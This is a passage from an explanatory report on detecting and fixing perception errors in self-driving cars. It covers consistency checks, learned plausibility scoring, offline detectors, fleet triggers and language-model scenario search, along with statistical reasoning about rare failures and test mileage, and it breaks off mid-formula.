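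In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied the language to two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, the most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. The school gives no counts or precision, but it describes one case in which a detector mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. A detector that made this mistake in every frame would satisfy the rule, because the rule only tests whether a classification is stable.

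Later versions of the language can also express how boxes overlap and where objects are relative to each other. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems* claims such checks work without labels "in some cases", which seems fair.

### Short programs that flag errors

Kang and colleagues took a less formal approach. Their model assertions are short programs that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a number, with zero meaning that nothing looks wrong. Four of them apply to road users:

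- *Flicker*: an object disappears and quickly comes back.
- *Appear*: an object is present only for a moment.
- *Multibox*: three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, as real vehicles rarely do.
- *Agree*: a box from the lidar detector has no counterpart among the camera detector's boxes.

None of the assertions took more than 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen flags from each assertion by hand. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flags from flicker, 88% from appear, 100% from multibox and 98% from agree. With only 50 samples, the true figure for agree could be as low as 89%.

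The high figure for flicker comes from a fixed street camera, not a moving car. The researchers didn't use flicker on nuScenes, their driving dataset, because its two frames a second were too few. Signs and other vehicles constantly hide objects from a moving car's camera, so flicker would probably produce more false flags there.

The assertions also found errors that the detector made with very high confidence. Some of the wrong boxes on the street video had higher confidence than 94% of all boxes. Uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, selects detections with confidence near the threshold for review, so it would have missed these errors.

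Unlike the other assertions, the agree assertion can catch an object that the camera detector never reports. In one example from nuScenes, the camera detector missed a car that the lidar detector had found. But both detectors may miss a mattress if they share a class list that doesn't include mattresses.

An assertion with high precision can still miss most errors, as one did in a small test on human labels. The researchers bought labels for 1,000 frames of the street video from Scale AI, a labelling company. They then used an assertion to check automatically whether each object kept the same class from frame to frame. The 469 labels contained 32 errors, and the assertion caught four. It can't detect consistent mistakes, such as an annotator labelling the same van as a truck in every frame.

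### Ranking by what is normal

Reviewers can check only a limited number of flags, so the order matters. Hand-written assertions rank them poorly, since it is hard to judge in advance whether a flickering car is more suspicious than three overlapping boxes. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, used old labels to learn which sizes and speeds are normal. Their software, Fixy, links boxes that overlap within a frame and from one frame to the next. It then scores each resulting track:

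score = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Each *p* measures how common a feature is for that class of object. In the researchers' example, a detector reports a truck in two frames. The truck's volume is 44.8 cubic metres in one frame (*p* = 0.37) and 45.9 in the other (*p* = 0.39), and its speed is 2 metres a second (*p* = 0.21). The score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) ÷ 3 = −1.17.

Fixy can search for objects that annotators missed and for the detector's own errors. To find missed objects, it removes any of the detector's tracks that overlap a human label and ranks the rest with the most plausible first. A truck of normal size that moves smoothly but has no label is probably real. Fixy can find the detector's errors without labels for the new recording. It replaces each *p* with 1 − *p*, so the least plausible tracks come first, such as a car that seems to travel at 300 mph.

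The researchers tested the search for missing labels on Lyft's public driving dataset, which a leading labelling company had annotated. At least one object lacked a label in 32 of the 46 validation scenes (69.6%). The team's blog post, Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, rounds this up to "over 70%". Several of the unlabelled vehicles were moving, and some were within 20 metres of the car.

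| Test | Fixy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels, Lyft: precision of the top ten | 69% | 32% to 39%, hand-written assertion |
| Missing labels, Toyota Research Institute's own data: precision of the top ten | 76% | 49% to 71%, hand-written assertion |
| Detector errors, five Lyft scenes: precision of the top ten | 82% | 42%, uncertainty sampling |

Before the last test, the researchers removed every error that the hand-written assertions had already found, so Fixy's 82% includes only errors that those assertions had missed. Some of these errors had a confidence as high as 95%.

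The researchers also searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects without labels. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten candidates for each class of object. That 75% detection rate is encouraging, but it comes from a single scene that had already failed an inspection. Fixy also found a motorcycle that both the labelling company and the institute's first audit had missed. Other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

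Missing labels distort the results of ordinary tests. If a detector finds a truck that nobody labelled, the tester counts it as a false alarm, so a better detector may score worse than one that misses the truck.

Fixy can't find an object that both the annotator and the detector overlooked. It also ranks ordinary objects higher when it searches for missing labels. A huge piece of machinery on a trailer would rank low because of its unusual volume, even if the detector had found it. Yet objects like that are the ones a car's perception system most needs to be trained on.

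### A slower model that can see the future

A car has to interpret each scan within a fraction of a second, without waiting for the next one, but a model in a data centre can take minutes and use later scans as well. If a distant shape turns out two seconds later to be a cyclist, the model can label it as one in the earlier scans.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, built such a model at Waymo. It takes a complete lidar recording and works in four steps:

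1. A large detector combines five scans and examines them at ten different rotations.
2. A tracker links the detections into objects.
3. The software collects all the laser points that belong to each object over the whole recording.
4. For a stationary object, another network merges the points and draws one box. For a moving one, it refines each box using the scans before and after it.

The table gives AP on Waymo's public dataset, with a required overlap of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians.

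| Detector | Scans used | AP, vehicles | AP, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 1 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 1 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| Waymo's large detector | 1 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| The same, with rotations | 5 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Complete offline model | All | 84.5 | 82.9 |

Using the whole recording added 4.8 points for vehicles but only 1.1 for pedestrians. The final step mostly improves boxes around objects the detector has already found, and there is less to improve in a pedestrian's box than in a lorry's.

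The model's labels come close to human ones. When three experienced annotators relabelled five recordings, their average AP for vehicles, measured against the official labels, was 86.5, and the model's was 85.4. Five recordings are too few to show that the model matches people in unusual scenes. The model missed sitting pedestrians and heavily obscured objects at a busy junction, and it wrongly labelled a car-shaped object as a vehicle.

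Qi and colleagues built the model to produce training labels and didn't test it for finding mistakes, but engineers can use it that way by running it on a recording and comparing the objects it detects with those the car reported at the time. The car may have missed an object that only the offline model detects, and an object that only the car reported may be a false alarm.

Suppose a car passes 10,000 pedestrians and misses 200. The offline model finds 150 of those 200 and also reports 50 people who aren't there. Reviewers would find that 75% of the 200 flags are real misses and conclude that the car misses 1.5% of pedestrians, when the true figure is 2%. Both models missed the remaining 50 pedestrians, probably because they were sitting, crouching or mostly hidden. More computing time doesn't help the offline model detect a posture that was rare in both models' training data.

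The tracker is another weakness. *DetZero* (2023), which takes Waymo's model as its baseline, points out that incomplete tracks worsen the results of the later steps. It therefore replaces the tracker with one built for offline use, which aims to recover more complete tracks.

### Comparison with a human driver

All the checks so far compare software with other software, or with itself. A human driver provides more independent evidence. Engineers can run the driving software in the background while a person drives, or later on the recording, and look for moments when the person did something the software would not have done.

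Suppose a driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the software plans to keep a constant speed. After one second, the two speeds differ by 4 metres a second. If the check flags any difference above 3 metres a second, it saves the clip. The driver's reaction can therefore reveal a miss that no tracker could have, such as a mattress that the detector never reported.

Most such differences have innocent explanations, such as a driver braking to park, to make a turning they nearly missed, or out of caution. Suppose that over 10,000 km, the driver and the software differ 50 times and the software is wrong in five of those cases. Reviewers would have to watch ten clips for each real mistake, which may still be worthwhile. They would also have to work out whether the detector, the prediction or the planner was at fault, since the driver's action doesn't show which one failed.

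The comparison ignores mistakes that wouldn't have changed the driving, such as a missed pedestrian walking away on the pavement. That is mostly an advantage, because those mistakes are harmless, but the same detector might later miss a pedestrian in the road. The comparison also fails when the driver makes the same mistake as the software, which is most likely in fog or low sun.

This method favours companies whose customers drive the cars themselves, because a robotaxi has no human driver to compare the software with. A robotaxi can still observe other people on the road, though. If three cars in a row swerve around a patch of road that the software classifies as empty, something is probably lying there.

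### Choosing clips on the car

Even unlabelled recordings are expensive to transmit. If eight cameras each produce 5 megabits of compressed video a second, one hour takes up 18 gigabytes. A million cars driven for an hour a day would produce 18 million gigabytes daily. Fleet triggers, which run on the car, reduce this by selecting which clips to upload. The car keeps the last few seconds of video in memory and, when a trigger fires, saves them along with the seconds that follow. A 20-second clip takes up 100 megabytes. If each car sends one every ten days, the fleet uploads 10,000 gigabytes a day, or about 1/1,800 of the video it produces.

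A trigger can be any check that needs little enough computation to run while driving. It can look for flickering objects, disagreement between radar and camera, hard braking or driver takeovers. The classifier that Ramanagopal and colleagues used took 5 milliseconds per frame, and they hadn't tried to speed it up. An offline model that needs future scans can't serve as a trigger, so engineers run it on the clips after the upload.

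Triggers can also be temporary. After two Waymos hit the same towed pickup, for example, engineers could have set the fleet to record every vehicle whose body pointed more than 10 degrees away from its direction of travel. This trigger would also have collected skidding cars and tracking errors, which would be useful too.

There are few public figures on how well triggers work. The closest comes from Waymo's rare-event dataset, for which human reviewers kept roughly 30% of the automatically selected driving. That figure measures how often the selected driving was unusual, not how often the software made a mistake in it.

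Mistakes that a trigger misses are also harder to recover than those that an archive search misses. If engineers think of a better check next year, they can run it on everything in the archive, but by then the car will have overwritten the clips that its triggers didn't select. Uploading a few clips at random helps, because people can label them and see what the triggers miss.

### Searching recordings in plain language

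Engineers may know what they want to find, such as an officer directing traffic, but have no tag for it. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested whether language models can search for such situations. The researchers wrote or generated 10,000 descriptions, such as a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain, for 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds each. A system has to decide whether a recording contains the described situation and, if so, mark the objects involved and the times.

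The most successful method gives a language model the description and a list of ready-made functions, such as one that finds turning vehicles. The language model writes a short program that combines these functions, and the program filters a list of tracked objects from a separate perception model.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of matching recordings that a system accepts and the percentage of non-matching recordings that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

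| Method | Balanced accuracy per recording |
|---|---|
| Detector that searches images for the description | 49.7% |
| Comparing pictures of each tracked object with the description | 51.1% to 52.8% |
| Generated program, with the best perception model's tracks | 71.8% |
| Generated program, with human-labelled tracks | 81.1% |

The image-searching detector often marked objects that weren't there. Every training image had contained at least one match, so the detector had never learned to return nothing.

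Even a balanced accuracy of 72% would produce many false alarms in a large archive. If 100 of 100,000 recordings show the situation, a system that is right 72% of the time on both kinds of recording would find 72 of the 100 and wrongly return almost 28,000 others. A stricter system that accepts 46% of the matches and rejects 98% of the rest has the same balanced accuracy, but it would find 46 and wrongly return about 2,000, which a team could review.

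The top entry in a 2025 competition on the same data was better than the researchers' own method at marking the right objects at the right times, but worse at deciding whether a recording contained the situation, with a balanced accuracy of 66.3% per recording.

Some errors come from the language. When the researchers used a model to generate descriptions and programs, it often reversed relationships, confusing a bicycle in front of a car with a car in front of a bicycle. Nobody checks the programs before they run in the search. The functions also couldn't express weather or lighting, so no program could search for rain.

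Work in 2026 has tried to fix these problems. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) adds functions that use a vision-language model to examine the images, and it runs each program on real recordings to find and repair systematic errors. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) argues for fixed search rules that engineers can inspect, combined with information from the images, because a language model may write a different program each time for the same request. Davidson and colleagues used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably write better programs.

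But better programs can't find an object that is missing from the tracks. Imperfect tracks caused the drop from 81% to 72%. If the tracks come from the car's own software, a search for pedestrians in the road won't return any that the car missed. Tracks from an offline model reduce this problem. A vision-language model that examines the images directly can avoid it, but only for visible objects that somebody thought to ask about. Davidson and colleagues also left out everything more than 50 metres away because current perception models do poorly at long range, but a car on a motorway has to recognise hazards from further away than that.

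Searching for a situation also doesn't show whether the car made a mistake in it. After finding 50 clips of officers directing traffic, engineers still have to compare the car's output with what the officers were doing.

### Matching the check to the mistake

A detector might miss a car for three frames, always classify a fast cyclist as a pedestrian, and never report a mattress in the lane.

| Check | Car missed for three frames | Cyclist always called a pedestrian | Mattress never reported |
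|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | Yes | No | No |
| Camera against lidar | If the lidar detector finds the car | If the check compares classes and the lidar detector gets it right | If the lidar detector reports it |
| Learned sizes and speeds | Probably not | Yes, if the speed is unusual for a pedestrian | No |
| Slower offline model | Probably | Probably | If it can report unfamiliar objects |
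| Human driver's reaction | Unlikely | If it changes the software's plan | If the driver avoids it |
| Search of the images in words | Unlikely | If somebody searches for cyclists and compares the results | If somebody searches for mattresses |

A box that disappears for three frames is the easiest mistake to find and the least dangerous, since a tracker can usually fill the gap. The undetected mattress is the most dangerous mistake and the hardest to find, and the most promising ways to find it use something other than the detector under test. A company that relied mainly on checks over time could remove thousands of flickering boxes and see fewer flags, yet its car could still fail to detect a mattress and hit it.

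A company has to label some recordings chosen at random, not by its checks, to find out which mistakes all the checks miss. If annotators find 40 serious misses in a random sample and the checks had flagged 30 of them, the checks catch about 75% of serious misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. The annotators should work without seeing the detector's boxes, because otherwise they may overlook the same objects the detector missed.

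## How much driving it takes to find rare mistakes

Test driving, like a random sample of recordings, may not reveal a rare mistake. A car that has driven a million miles without missing a pedestrian may never miss one, or it may miss one every two million miles.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of failure, and let *p* be the unknown chance of that failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

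- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small

If a car drives *n* miles without a mistake, the upper bound on its mistake rate is about 3/*n* per mile at 95% confidence, because a car with a higher rate would have a record this clean less than 5% of the time. A million clean miles therefore rule out rates above about three per million miles. The same rule works for encounters, so a car that has stopped correctly for 1,000 closed gates might still hit up to about three in every 1,000 on average.

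Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet was no worse.

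At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, up from the 220.6 million it counted three months earlier. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) also puts the pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the fleet probably passed 275 million within about a week.

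That doesn't settle the question about deaths. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, and Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The human death rate also covers every kind of road, including freeways, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets.

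Tesla is much further from having enough data. In December 2026, Kothari reported Tesla's claim that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, and noted that the total might include supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Even if every mile was driverless and nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

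A fleet can therefore collect this evidence only by driving a great deal, which exposes the public to the risk being measured. RAND warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until many of them were on the road.

### Repeated routes and changing software

The rule applies only if each mile is an independent test. Suppose a car drives the same 100-mile route 10,000 times without a failure. If failures come from passing events, such as a branch falling into the road, all million miles count as separate tests. But if they come from fixed features, such as an oddly placed pole, the car has repeated the same 100 tests 10,000 times. The upper bound on the failure rate for roads elsewhere is then about three per 100 miles instead of three per million.

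Waymo's miles fall between these extremes. They come from only five metropolitan areas, and 8.6 million of them were driven in Atlanta. For a failure that depends on something found only in Atlanta, the bound is about 31 times weaker than the one based on the national total. The total gives no direct bound on failures caused by local features of cities where Waymo hasn't driven.

Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that cars with the same software share its defects, so a thousand of them can drive for months without failing and then fail together when the weather changes.

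Software updates cause a different problem, because a clean record is evidence only about the version that was driving. If Waymo replaced its software completely every quarter, the current version would have driven at most about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Engineers can add the miles from earlier versions if they assume that no update made the car more dangerous. That assumption is often reasonable for a small change but less so for a new perception network, which may make mistakes the old one didn't.

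### One common fault or a thousand rare ones

The total failure rate doesn't show how hard the failures will be to remove. One car might have a single fault that shows up every 10,000 miles, while another has a thousand faults that each show up every 10 million miles. Both cars fail once every 10,000 miles on average.

| After a million test miles | One common fault | A thousand rare faults |
|---|---|---|
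| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Different faults found | 1 | About 95 |
| Average distance between failures once engineers fix them | No more failures | About 11,050 miles |

The chance of encountering a given rare fault in a million miles is 1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%, so a million miles of driving would reveal about 95 of the thousand. Even if every repair works perfectly, the failure rate falls by less than 10%.

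After 30 million miles, the engineers would have encountered 95% of the rare faults, and Waymo now drives more than that in three months. A large fleet can therefore find faults this rare if somebody notices the failures.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a much more pessimistic hypothetical example, in which a car has one unsafe "surprise" every million miles and a company tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and engineers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, and the test finds only about 1% of them. Fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 100 billion miles would take 500 years.

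This is the heavy-tail argument, named after a distribution in which very rare events together make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough. The car would also have to recognise new situations and cope with them.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains where so many surprises could come from. Many are new combinations of familiar things. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. The detector may reliably recognize the person, pole and sign in both cases, but the car should drive on after the pedestrian has crossed and wait for the worker to turn the sign. Just 50 ordinary features can form 19,600 combinations of three, though most wouldn't require unusual driving.

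Koopman thinks robotaxi companies have already conceded the point by employing remote assistants, but he warns that machine learning systems tend to be too confident in unfamiliar situations to trigger a request for help.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has published a measurement of the tail. Koopman chose 100,000 kinds as an illustration, and his slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

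Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that learning is difficult whenever dangerous events are rare and depend on many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and what everyone nearby is doing. They don't consider the shape of the tail the main problem. Ordinary driving data can outnumber dangerous events by more than a million to one, while existing techniques for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in Tech Brew that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful.

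Liu and Feng also give a mathematical version of the argument. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections from many examples. Suppose the corrections from ordinary driving cancel out on average but vary a lot, and only one example in a million teaches the network something about danger. If ordinary corrections are as large as the useful ones, the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be if training left out ordinary driving, so the useful signal is lost in the noise.

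Liu and Feng say this assumption fits best at the start of training. Later, a detector already recognises ordinary cars and needs only tiny corrections for them, so the theorem probably exaggerates the difficulty from then on. But they still seem right that, in practice, as a car gets safer it produces fewer of the events its engineers need to improve it further.

### Whether models can generalise across rare cases

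The best reply is that engineers don't have to find every fault. Ed Olson of May Mobility agrees with Koopman that nobody can collect all the strange situations, but is more hopeful. He told Tech Brew that a system that understands how people behave needs far less driving than the hundreds of millions of miles it takes to learn by rote. A 16-year-old who has just passed driver's education can reason through situations she has never seen. Liu and Feng list better generalisation as one of three possible remedies, and note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. But new drivers crash more than experienced ones, so reasoning evidently doesn't replace all experience.

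How much this helps depends on how many similar faults each repair also fixes. Suppose the thousand rare faults belong to 20 families of 50, such as people in unusual postures or vehicles being towed. Engineers again drive a million miles and repair the about 95 faults they find, but now each repair may also fix others in the same family.

| Chance that a repair also cures any other given fault in its family | Fall in the total failure rate |
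|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 100% | 99% |

The outlook is much better if repairing one fault also fixes half of the related faults in its family, even though the car still encounters very few of the faults. Koopman's larger numbers also become manageable if the 100,000 surprises belong to a few hundred such families.

The two views predict different results, so a company could test them. If engineers have to fix the thousand faults one by one, they should find about 95 in the first million miles and 86 new ones in the second. If every repair also fixes all the related faults, they should find almost no new ones in the second million. The comparison has to use the same kinds of road, because a company that starts driving on freeways will find new faults even if its software generalises well.

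A more direct test would be to divide newly discovered failures into two groups at random, then use one to improve the software and keep the other for testing. If failures in the test group fell nearly as much as those in the first group, the repairs would also be working on cases the engineers hadn't used. The two groups must not share near-copies of the same event, such as two recordings of the same towed truck.

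Public evidence doesn't yet show which view is right. El Español emphasises that Waymo's lower injury rate has held up as its fleet has grown, as Olson would expect. But injury rates don't show how many kinds of mistake the cars make. Waymo's safety recalls describe some repeated faults, including sixteen collisions with gates and chains, so not all of its faults are one-offs. The recalls are also weak evidence, because a repeated fault is more likely to lead to a recall.

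### How many misses a car can afford

Deaths and injuries are so rare that engineers would like to set a target for perception mistakes instead. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, researchers at Intel and Mobileye, devised an error budget, a calculation of how many perception errors a car can make while still meeting a target for collisions. In its simplest form it is:

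collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × chance of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision

An error counts as severe if it changes the planner's decision and could cause a crash with serious or fatal injuries. The full model adds up missed objects and false alarms separately for different speeds and kinds of road.

For the second factor, Oboril and colleagues used 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. They counted a car as at risk if the vehicle ahead was braking or the car was less than five seconds from hitting a slower vehicle. They left out false alarms because one would cause a serious rear-end collision only if it made the car brake hard for more than a second.

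| Speed | Share of driving | Chance of being in a risky situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting each speed range by its share of driving gives an overall chance of 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would cause a collision. The paper also gives 0.176 as the overall figure, but that is the value for the middle speed range.

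German drivers cause a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours on motorways. To do about as well, a car could have at most one severe miss every 20,000 hours. The next table uses the 3/*n* rule to show how long a test without any severe misses would have to be, and compares that with BDD100K's 1,100 hours.

| Target: hours between serious collisions | Hours allowed per severe miss | Test hours needed without one | Equivalent in BDD100Ks |
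|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, roughly human | 20,000 | 60,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 600,000 | 545 |
| 10 million | 2 million | 6 million | 5,450 |

If a detector made no severe misses in all of BDD100K, testers could conclude only that it averages less than about one per 370 hours. Even that would require labels for every moment, but annotators labelled only about 22 hours as continuous tracking clips. The dataset is useful for finding common weaknesses and comparing conditions, but it is far too small to show that a car is safe. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, as Kalra and Paddock did, Waymo's fleet drives about 2 million hours a quarter. That is enough time, but nobody could label all of it by hand.

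Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction. They tested the lidar detector PointPillars on 5,040 seconds of Lyft's recordings and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12.1 missed frames per hour (17 ÷ 1.4 hours). Multiplying that by 19.9% gives 2.4 collisions an hour, or one every 25 minutes. The paper gives the rate as 12.1 per second, but its final result, a collision about every 1,523 seconds, fits only the hourly figure.

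No real car would crash that often, and Oboril and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. They assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They combined Lyft's recordings with traffic data from German motorways because no public set of motorway recordings was large enough for testing perception. They also counted each of the 17 missed frames separately. Counting them as three misses gives a collision about every 2.3 hours, but even that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three events. A real car would also have several sensors and a better detector.

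The model's deeper weakness is that it treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. Heavy spray can hide the vehicle ahead and also cause its driver to brake. If misses are more common when the car is most at risk, multiplying the averages underestimates the collision rate, as it did for two sensors in the same fog. An error budget is therefore best used as a rough guide to how good perception has to be. For motorway driving, that means at least thousands of hours between severe misses.

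### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Testers can estimate how much of the tail is still missing from what they have found so far. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of things seen exactly once:

share of future failures that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in a million miles, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. About 40% of the next failures should then be of kinds engineers haven't seen, which is about one every 25,000 miles.

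The estimate works well on the earlier example. With a thousand rare faults, about 90 would appear exactly once among the 100 failures, so the estimate would be that 90% of future failures will come from faults not yet seen. That is correct, since the roughly 905 unseen faults account for 90% of the original failure rate. With one common fault, all 100 failures would come from that same fault, so the estimate would be zero.

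A related formula predicts how many new kinds of mistake will appear if testers double the mileage. It is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. In the example, this is 90.5 − 4.5 + 0.2 ≈ 86. The predictions become unreliable well beyond double the original distance.

Both methods assume that future driving will resemble past driving and that the software stays the same. Their results also depend on how people define a kind of failure. If "hit a pole" is one kind, a second collision with a pole is a repeat. If engineers also record the pole's material, its position and what stood beside it, nearly every failure will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A sensible definition would group failures that the same repair is likely to fix, although engineers may not know which failures those are until they have tried the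 repair.

The methods can't count failures that nobody notices, and they don't account for how severe each failure is. The 40% might consist only of scraped bumpers or include a child the car failed to detect.

### Testing rare scenes on purpose

A tester who knows that a situation is dangerous can collect examples of it instead of waiting for them to come up. Suppose pedestrians crossing in low sun make up one in 100,000 scenes. The tester collects 1,000 such scenes and the car fails in 20 of them, or 2%. These failures then occur in 0.02 ÷ 100,000 of all scenes, or one in 5 million. The tester would have needed about 100 million randomly chosen scenes to see 20 such failures.

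The method, a form of importance sampling, depends on three things:

- The tester must know how common the situation is. If it is really one in 10,000 scenes, the failure rate is ten times higher.
- The chosen scenes must be typical of that situation. Twenty failures at a famously bad junction would give too high a rate.
- The result covers only the situations somebody chose to test.

Ordinary recordings may contain too few examples of a situation to estimate how common it is. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, modelled how road users with limited information and attention make decisions. They used the model to estimate the probability of rare behaviour and to generate new traffic situations. Because the model stands in for missing data, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model describes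 real behaviour.

Testers can also learn from near misses. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates how often that measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. A drive that comes within half a second of a crash is a better starting point for finding crashes than one that never comes within ten seconds. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their article, argue that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the software can learn what prevented a crash.

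Importance sampling becomes less reliable as scenes get more complicated. Testers convert the results to a real failure rate by multiplying them by a correction factor for each variable they changed, such as the speed of a nearby car or the moment it brakes. If each variable multiplies the variance by 1.5, ten variables multiply it by about 58 and fifty by more than 600 million. Liu and Feng say that most such tests are therefore limited to short scenes with few moving vehicles.

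### Accelerated simulation

In work published in 2023, Feng, Liu and other researchers tried to overcome this limit with dense deep reinforcement learning. They trained a neural network to control the other vehicles in a simulation and make manoeuvres that are dangerous for the car under test. The network learns only from safety-critical moments, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would use every moment of every drive, nearly all of them uneventful. Liu and Feng report that this greatly reduced the noise in training, both in theory and in experiments.

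Testers still have to convert the simulated crashes into a real-world crash rate. Suppose the traffic model has one driver in 100,000 cutting in dangerously close, and the simulation raises that to one in 100. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If such drivers are twice as common on real roads as in the traffic model, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

The method also needs a good rule for deciding which moments are critical. The Uber system in Tempe began misclassifying the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit her. A rule that kept only the last two seconds would discard the start of that failure.

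To test perception, the simulation must also reproduce what the sensors would record. If it gives the planner the true position of every vehicle, it can reveal driving faults but not objects the perception system would miss. If it generates camera images, a detector may fail because the images look artificial, or succeed because they leave out glare that would have caused a mistake on the road.

Koopman warned in his 2018 slides that simulation tests only "things you have thought of", but Waymo says that closed-loop simulation lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. Both can be partly right, because a simulator can combine a known cyclist, a known truck and heavy rain in a way that nobody planned, but it is less likely to produce a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. Waymo says it uses an automated critic to look for bad driving across tens of billions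 of simulated miles, but it doesn't publish how many faults it found in simulation before they appeared on the road.

That number would be valuable evidence. A company could also simulate situations common enough to measure on real roads, then compare the simulated and real failure rates. If the simulated car misses pedestrians at night half as often as the real one, the simulation probably underestimates failures in rarer situations too.

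## Repairing a mistake and checking that the repair holds

Once engineers know about a mistake, they have to remove it without creating others. Suppose a detector has missed a road worker crouching behind a row of cones. Retraining it on that one clip might teach it to find only that one worker, so engineers go through a longer cycle:

1. Collect similar scenes, by searching the archive or setting a trigger on the fleet's cars.
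2. Label the workers in them, and correct any old labels that left crouching workers out.
3. Retrain the detector on the new scenes and the old ones together.
4. Replay the original failure, along with earlier failures the company has stored.
5. Test the new version on ordinary driving, to find mistakes that the old version didn't make.
6. Release it to a few cars, then to the rest.
7. Monitor the fleet to see whether the mistake comes back.

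Engineers need to set aside some of the new scenes for testing, and none of these should be near-copies of the training scenes. If they have 300 scenes from 100 work sites, they might train on the scenes from 80 sites and test on those from the other 20.

Developers also have to decide how much weight to give the new scenes. If they add 2,000 images to a million old ones, the new images make up only 0.2% and may hardly affect the detector. Showing each new image ten times raises the share to about 2%. But the detector then trains on the same few workers over and over, and it may memorise them or start reporting rubbish bags as crouching people.

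### How quickly error falls with more data

In many tasks, researchers have found that error falls roughly as a power law of the amount of training data:

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *D*^α

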